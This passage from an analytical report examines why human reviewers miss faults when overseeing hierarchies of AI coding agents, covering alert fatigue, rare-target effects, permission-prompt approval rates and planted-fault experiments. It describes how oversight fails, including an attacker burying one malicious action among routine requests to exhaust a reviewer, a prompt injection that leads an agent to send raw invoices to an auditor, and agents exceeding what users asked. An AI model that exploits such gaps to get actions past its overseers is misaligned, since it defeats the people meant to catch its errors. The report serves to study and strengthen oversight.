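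Agreement between agents may add to automation bias. One developer studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two different agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the answer when they agreed. In an agent hierarchy, though, three reviewers that agree may all be running on the same model and working from the same incomplete brief.

Automation bias can explain a mistaken approval when the record was available and the principal either didn't open it or read it without taking it in. It doesn't explain mistakes caused by evidence that agents lower in the hierarchy lost before it reached the principal.

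Only part of this extension has been tested. The flight experiments show that people follow wrong automated advice even when they can see contrary evidence, and the interviews show that developers judge agents by their plans and summaries. Neither varied the number of layers between the person and the work. To measure the effect of adding layers, researchers could hide the same faults at different depths of an agent hierarchy, give people access to all the records, and compare how many faults they catch at each depth.

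### When deferring is sensible

A principal may be rational to defer to a system that is usually right, as the uninformed superior was in Aghion and Tirole's model. Skitka's first experiment supports this, because the students with the aid did better overall.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
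| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. The students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the events it handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 events it mishandled. If all errors are equally serious, the aid is worth having. But if an error on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an error on the others, the students would have been better off without it. The comparison somewhat favors the students without the aid, because they never had to resist a wrong instruction.

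Average accuracy can't show whether a reviewer catches rare, serious faults. If agents are right in 99 cases out of 100 and the principal approves everything, the principal's decisions are also right 99% of the time, but the principal catches none of the faults.

A good track record on serious faults in particular would make deferring easier to defend. But if Bainbridge is right, a principal who can catch such faults today may lose that ability over the years, with little change in average accuracy.

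## Alert fatigue and the difficulty of spotting rare faults

A principal who still has the skill to catch a serious fault can miss it for other reasons. Their attention may fade over a long session, or they may have seen so many false warnings that they no longer take new ones seriously. They may also miss a fault simply because faults are rare, even when they are rested and have had no false warnings. These causes need different remedies, though people often call them all "alert fatigue". A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't make the warnings more accurate. In the stricter sense, *alert fatigue* is a declining response to warnings or requests as their number grows and most prove harmless.

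### Two hours in front of a clock

In the Second World War, radar operators in British aircraft missed German submarines that they should have detected. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his test, described in *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps, and had to respond whenever it moved twice the usual distance. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of these double steps.

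Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that Mackworth could reduce or remove it by giving people a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment by another researcher, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

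Researchers still disagree about what changes during the session. The observers may become worse at telling a double step from a single one. They may still see the difference just as well but become more reluctant to report a step they aren't sure about. Or they may daydream or doze off for part of the time. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two changes, because they also produce fewer responses of every kind.

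A developer who watches a running tree of agents for anything odd is in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers. Answering an occasional permission request is different, because the request interrupts the developer and stays on the screen until they respond, whereas the double step the volunteers watched for was over in a moment. Someone working through a queue of several hundred requests is probably somewhere in between, and could at least take breaks.

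### Warnings that doctors click away

The best-studied false warnings are the ones doctors see when prescribing drugs by computer. The software checks each prescription for allergies, overdoses and dangerous combinations, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. Heleen van der Sijs, a project leader for such a system at Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital, recalls in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) that doctors admitted overriding warnings without reading them.

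*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety warnings. A later review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%. Doctors at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings even though these were about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

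Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded by having to sort through too many uninformative warnings while doing complicated work, or they may become desensitised to warnings they have seen many times. The data covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings over three and a half years.

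The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

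Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That was a flu vaccination reminder, and late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

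The study compares clinicians in ordinary practice, so something else about those who received many reminders could explain part of the difference. The drug warnings add little evidence either way, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall.

Repeated requests should be common in an agent hierarchy. If six verifiers in the web shop each ask to run the same test script, the developer sees six nearly identical requests. If the fifth would run the script against the live customer database instead of a copy, the developer may well treat it like the first four. Ancker and colleagues found that after clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats. For drug warnings, the figure was 99.9%.

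*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and commented 28% less. The paper discusses three possible explanations: reviewers had learned that the code was usually good, were under pressure from a backlog, or had become less careful out of habit. It leans towards habit because approval rose while comments fell, and it argues that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. This argument is not very strong, since reviewers with good reason to trust the code would also find less to comment on and might sensibly inspect it less. The paper accepts that some of the decline may be rational.

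### When an override is the right decision

Doctors can be right to override a high proportion of warnings, because many are wrong or contain nothing new to the doctor. The patient's allergy record may be out of date. The patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may know the risk, consider the treatment worth it and plan to monitor the patient. In two of the studies that van der Sijs discusses, 36.5% and 39% of the warnings were false. Reviewers in one study agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override even valid warnings.

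Harm after an override also seems uncommon. Three studies found that adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden warnings. Two of them also assessed whether the harm was preventable, and found that preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

Other studies are less reassuring. One in the same review found that doctors overrode 48% of correct warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode drug-interaction warnings most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending on the warnings and the setting.

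The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people review warnings. When nearly all warnings are false, a perfect reviewer overrides almost as many as someone who dismisses them all unread. Their average accuracy would also be nearly the same, so only the catch rate, the share of real faults each reviewer catches, would distinguish them.

### One tool in a hundred displays

People also miss rare things even when they have had no false warnings. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

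Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found this effect in people trained to search luggage. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had experts read the same mammograms during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. The experts missed 30% of the cancers during clinical work but only 12% in the other set, according to the trade-press article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

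Extremely rare targets may be even harder to find. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, because the study did not compare how well players found the same item when it was common and when it was rare.

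### How rarity raises the threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, distinguishes a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones from the level of suspicion they need before they act. In this model, every item arouses some suspicion. Faulty items arouse more on average, but some sound items look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer stops every item whose suspicion level exceeds a certain *threshold*. With a higher threshold, the reviewer stops fewer sound items but misses more faults, even though their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

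In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each group, and the two averages lie a distance $d'$ apart. Let $p$ be the share of items that are faulty, and suppose that missing a fault costs $k$ times as much as stopping a sound item. Measured from the average for sound items, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{k\,p}$$

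Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of $d' = 2$, and missing a fault is as bad as stopping a sound item. If half the items are faulty, the best threshold is 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of the faults. If only 1% are faulty, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and the reviewer misses 90% of them. The higher threshold still leads to fewer mistakes overall when faults are this rare. The reviewer makes nine or ten mistakes per 1,000 items, compared with about 159 at a threshold of 1, nearly all of which would be sound items stopped.

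The old threshold is again the best one if a missed fault does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, which may well be true of an agent that can delete a database. But the principal notices the harm from a needless stop at once, because it delays work they want finished, while a missed fault may go unnoticed for months.

The experiments mostly fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose substantially, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller than their average because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when studies with weak results go unpublished.

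In an influential model, people give up a search sooner and need stronger evidence to report a target when targets are rare. A reviewer who has read 50 harmless reports may therefore open fewer files for the next one and need stronger evidence to object to it. People may also miss some targets because they press the usual key before they have finished thinking, and they can catch these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

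*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. If mind wandering is the main cause, the low-prevalence effect is more like the vigilance decrement than the threshold account suggests, and breaks might help with both.

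Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people were told after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly hear that nothing was there. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even shift the other way and count more borderline cases as targets. A principal rarely learns whether an approval was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on principals. However, work that continues smoothly after every approval could feel like confirmation.

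A second reviewer may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias. They then tend to make the same errors, so combining their answers doesn't remove the errors.

All of these experiments used pictures or simple signals, but permission requests and summaries are texts that a person has to reason about. The experiments' miss rates are therefore no substitute for measuring how often people catch faults when overseeing coding agents.

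### Fifty-three false alarms for each fault

The share of faults in the principal's queue depends on the filter as well as on the agents. Suppose a filter catches 95% of faulty actions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and one action in 1,000 is faulty. The number of false alarms for each real fault in the queue is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.999}{0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 53$$

With 999 sound actions for every faulty one, a filter that wrongly flags 5% of sound actions would raise about 50 false alarms for each faulty action. A principal who spent 30 seconds on each flagged item would come across a real fault about every 27 minutes. At six minutes an item, it would take more than five hours.

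A filter that caught every fault would still send up 50 false alarms for each one. To send up only one false alarm per fault, it would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of sound actions. In the earlier example of a tree with 625 workers, the layers passed 20 items an hour to the principal, eight of them real faults. If the filter with 50 false alarms per fault replaced those layers, the principal would get about 636 items an hour, 12 of them real faults.

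Now suppose developers improve the agents until only one action in 10,000 is faulty, and keep the same filter.

| In 100,000 actions | One fault per 1,000 | One fault per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 100 | 10 |
| Faulty actions flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Sound actions flagged | 4,995 | about 5,000 |
| False alarms per real fault | 53 | 526 |
| Share of flagged items that are faulty | 1.9% | 0.19% |

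The queue is almost as long as before, but it contains a tenth as many faults. Both alert fatigue and the low-prevalence effect should get worse. The principal has more reason to think that any given warning is false, and needs more evidence before stopping an action. Each remaining fault is therefore harder to spot, even if it looks just like the ones the principal used to catch. The remaining faults may also be less obvious, since developers probably removed the crude ones first.

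Better agents are still an improvement overall. Suppose the principal catches 70% of the flagged faults when one action in 1,000 is faulty, but only 30% when one in 10,000 is. The number of faults that get through would fall from about 34 to about seven. This roughly fivefold drop is a large gain, but about half of what the tenfold improvement in the agents would suggest. A principal who judged their reviewing by how rarely things went wrong would conclude that it was improving, even though their catch rate had more than halved.

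### A reviewer who wears out

If each false alarm makes the reviewer less reliable, a filter that escalates more actions can let more danger through. Turan (June 2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for coding agents. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets the action run if the score is below a cut-off and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability $r$, the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, $\ell$:

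$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity $C$ of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaches 60% at the 45th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

Dangerous actions get through when a guard escalates too few actions for review, or so many that the worn-out reviewer approves the dangerous ones. Turan ran the model on 125 actions with different cut-offs and capacities.

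| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger getting through at that rate | Danger getting through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer can handle 25 requests, the best guard lets 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% for a guard that escalates everything. The best guard still escalates 80 requests, over three times the reviewer's capacity, because it is poor at judging these actions and letting more of them run without review would be worse.

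The result comes from a simulation in which no person reviewed anything. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of escalating less follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly among the 125, about half of them would get through under full escalation because of the curve alone. A gentler curve could make full escalation the best policy.

The 125 actions are also unusual. Turan alone labelled them, and chose mostly hard cases. Of the 125, 83 count as dangerous because they need approval or should never run, far more than one in 1,000. Three language models, given different instructions to simulate reviewers, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. One rated 87 actions safe and another only 45.

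The modelled reviewer also differs from the people in the other studies. They tire equally with every request, whether it is informative or the fifth copy of the same one, and never recover, although Mackworth found that a break could restore performance. They also make no mistakes while fresh, so Turan regards the figures for danger getting through as lower bounds. Turan proposes a study with human reviewers to measure the real fatigue curve. Until then, the model shows only that, if each request makes the reviewer less reliable, asking about a harmless action weakens later reviews as well as taking time to answer, so what the guard leaves out matters as well as what it escalates.

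An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, again with a capacity of 25, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after only 50 of these actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions. But by about 250, the reviewer was worn out in this case too, and the attack succeeded about 80% of the time.

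## Rubber-stamping of approval requests in coding agents

Turan's reviewer was simulated, but Anthropic and several research groups have measured how real people answer requests from agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An approval is a rubber stamp only if it involved no scrutiny that could have changed the decision. The approval rate can't establish this because it doesn't show what users would have done if the requests had been dangerous.

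### What an approval rate leaves open

An approval rate has the same weakness as the override rate for drug warnings, and it can make a careless reviewer look strict. If ten of an agent's 10,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random approves 97% but stops, on average, only 0.3 of the ten dangerous ones.

The catch rate does distinguish these two reviewers, since one catches 100% of faulty requests and the other 3%. To measure it, researchers have to know which requests are faulty, which is easiest if they plant some themselves. They also need to count how many harmless requests each reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything also catches 100% of the faulty ones.

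A person can rubber-stamp even a request they have read carefully. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The command looks the same if the project's build script also deletes data or reads a password. A developer who studies the approval prompt for a full minute still can't tell whether the script is harmless without opening it.

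This also happens in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### From 93% to 97%

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. By August it had risen to 97%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer objectionable commands. The mix of users answering prompts may also have changed. In March, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions in the user's place, and people who switched to it mostly stopped answering prompts. Anthropic doesn't break down either figure in a way that separates these explanations.

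Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests many users are approving them by reflex. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users who let the agent run almost anything without asking is either nearly half or nearly a quarter. Permission checks are also switched off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

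The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remain after users have removed others, and it excludes sessions with no prompts. A broad rule amounts to advance approval, because users get no prompt at which to stop the commands it covers. This may be sensible when the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project with no passwords or customer data, but much less so on a company's live servers. In 80 of the 290 incident reports, users had let the agent take all actions without asking.

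People who switch off the prompts may still be supervising the agent. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to intervene when something looks wrong instead of approving each step.

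### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they refuse single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The rejections do show that users don't approve everything they are shown, and a person usually has to read at least part of a plan to object to it.

However, a developer can reject a plan without finding a fault in it. The web shop's developer might send back a sound plan because it uses an unfamiliar library, or because reading it made them realise they wanted something else. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the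 developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Most of these objections are about the direction of the work, which is easier to judge from a plan than from a command.

Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands. If a third of plans don't match what the developer wants and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who is equally careful with both will reject far more plans. Nobody has published a catch rate for faults planted in Claude Code's plans, so the 39% can't be compared directly with the results of Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands.

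### One dangerous command in each session

For that experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.

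The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the six, and the other two numbers follow from the totals. The testers would have added very little to the check. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

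Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Research on alert fatigue would predict this decline. But if the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, and still missed 874. Fatigue within the session therefore accounts for only about 4% of the misses.

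Something else must explain the rest. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have understood what the command would do. The dangerous command was also one among many ordinary ones, and people often miss rare targets even when they are not tired. Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who saw 50 prompts before it may have differed from the others, such as by working faster.

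### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A command that would delete someone's files is less alarming in an environment set up for a study, and some testers may have correctly reasoned that nothing there could do real damage. A developer whose own code is at risk would probably check commands more carefully.

The testers' knowledge of programming is also uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes, calls them "paid developers". The article doesn't list the dangerous commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it's hard to tell how much better than chance they did. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all prompts, so a catch rate of 5% late in a session could be little more than the usual rate of refusal.

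Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it may have affected which comparisons Anthropic ran and reported. In March, when auto mode was new, Anthropic compared the check with a careful reviewer and called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who examines every action, but in August it compared the check with typical users.

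The check also looks weaker on harder cases than on the clearly dangerous commands behind the 89% result. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because the check doesn't examine some file edits.

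Anthropic's other comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These developers had something at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the percentages don't apply to unflagged sessions.

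Willison agrees that asking people to approve actions every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists planted instructions.

An average can also obscure the fact that some people review more carefully when the stakes are high. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but switches it off and verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. His catch rate in those sessions could be far above 13.6%.

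### Other experiments with planted faults

No one seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but three smaller studies used faults that the researchers knew about.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

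| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

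People who saw the full log approved far fewer unsafe requests than people who saw only a short description, and were only slightly more likely to refuse legitimate ones. Poor approval prompts therefore probably cause some of what looks like rubber-stamping. The further gain from stating the consequence is less certain, because the groups were so small that it could be due to chance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user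 was travelling. Many of those who allowed the call may have read the request and liked the idea, which would not be rubber-stamping, even though the study counts the call as overreach.

In the third study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers evaluated finished code instead of permission prompts. A coding agent wrote short Python functions for them, some with a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes where they found it.

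These people had no long queue of prompts and could take their time, but they still missed most of the hidden defects. Asking a principal whether they are sure would evidently reveal little about whether they had checked properly.

The catch rates in the four experiments range from about 14% to 76%, probably in part because faults were more common in some than in others. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and the volunteers may have become suspicious after the first few, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command. The low-prevalence effect would make rare faults easier to miss. But the people, the tasks and the meaning of "fault" also differed, so the smaller studies neither confirm nor refute the 13.6% figure. They do suggest that people can catch a much larger share of faults under other conditions.

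### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In a survey of developers reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most respondents (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

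Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%), so knowing about the risks didn't seem to make them more careful. Wu and colleagues still found a difference after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, and the answers are self-reported.

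### When the request comes from a tree

Anthropic's testers saw the actual command from a single agent. A principal also sees a subagent's command, but usually without the history behind it. That missing history may matter, since reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw the exact action without its history approved 43% of the unsafe requests. In a tree of agents, the history may also be spread across several agents' records. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said of subagents that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing.

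With a tree of agents, the principal can also reach the fiftieth prompt much sooner. If 20 subagents each ask for permission once every ten minutes, the principal reaches 50 prompts in 25 minutes. If the principal responds as Anthropic's testers did, their catch rate will be near its lowest by then.

A principal who reads a summary has less information than Anthropic's testers had, because the summary usually omits the command. A summary might still receive more attention than a command. Like a plan, it describes the work in ordinary language and in terms the principal cares about, so it could prompt the kind of objection that leads people to send back 39% of plans. Unlike a plan, though, a summary doesn't require the principal's answer before the work begins. Neither Anthropic nor the other researchers tested whether people catch more or fewer faults in summaries from a hierarchy.

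In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers read two-sentence consequence statements that described what had happened and what the action would do. They decided slightly faster with these statements than with the full log, but the statements were all correct and came from a trusted record of events, not from the agents' own accounts. The statements did not improve decisions where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with the statement and seven of 30 with the log.

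The automated check assesses actions against what the user has asked for, but inside a subagent the orchestrator's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so whatever the orchestrator ordered looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when an agent delegates a task, and can block the delegation. It runs the check again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has misled it. This last check only attaches a warning for the agent that started the subagent. In a deeper tree, that agent may be several layers below the principal, who depends on every layer in between to pass the warning on.

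## What supervisors looked at in large agent deployments

There are no experiments on people who supervise several layers of agents, so the closest evidence is a handful of accounts from organisations that have run dozens, hundreds or thousands of agents at once. Four of these accounts, all from 2026, give some idea of how many agents and layers there were, what the supervisors looked at, how often they stepped in and how faults were found.

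### Hundreds of agents build a browser

In January 2026, Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

Cursor's first arrangement had no hierarchy. Agents claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Some agents held the lock too long or did not release it, and others failed while holding it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then replaced the lock with a simpler rule, under which an agent's change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole project work.

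The next arrangement divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without regard to the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Cursor had also tried an "integrator" for quality control and resolving conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. The speed came partly from removing this agent, which would have looked at how the workers' output fitted together.

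Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that nobody intervened during the week. People had supervised the agents beforehand. Lin writes that getting the agents to coordinate well and stay focused took extensive experimentation with their instructions.

Almost as soon as Cursor announced the browser, outside developers noticed that the project's automated checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added the instructions, and Willison (2026) describes following them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post that borrows Lin's title. The browser worked and displayed legible pages, but one tab had a garbled name, a huge plus icon floated near Google's search button, and a quotation mark on his own site appeared in the wrong places. He was still impressed. A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and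 delete Chrome today".

Anyone could spot these faults by using the browser for a minute. Security flaws are harder to see, and they matter more in a program that handles passwords and opens pages written by strangers. Neither Willison nor Goldman reports a security review.

Cursor was more careful with its own code editor, which customers depend on. Its agents spent over three weeks moving the editor from one programming framework to another, with 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed the company's automated checks at that stage, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review".

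### One engineer and a million assertions

Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used fewer agents and followed them much more closely. Bun is a program for running JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and it suffered from memory leaks and crashes. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate all of it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such faults. The work took 11 days. Sumner described it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), published in July.

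Sumner ran about 50 of Claude Code's dynamic workflows, in which a script coordinates the agents. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. The arrangement was wide but hardly deep, since the agents worked directly under scripts that he could have Claude rewrite. In a typical loop, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

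The reviewing agents saw the proposed change but none of the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. In one case, a reviewer found that the new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, freed memory that another part of the program was still using. The principal of an agent hierarchy usually sees the explanation without the work.

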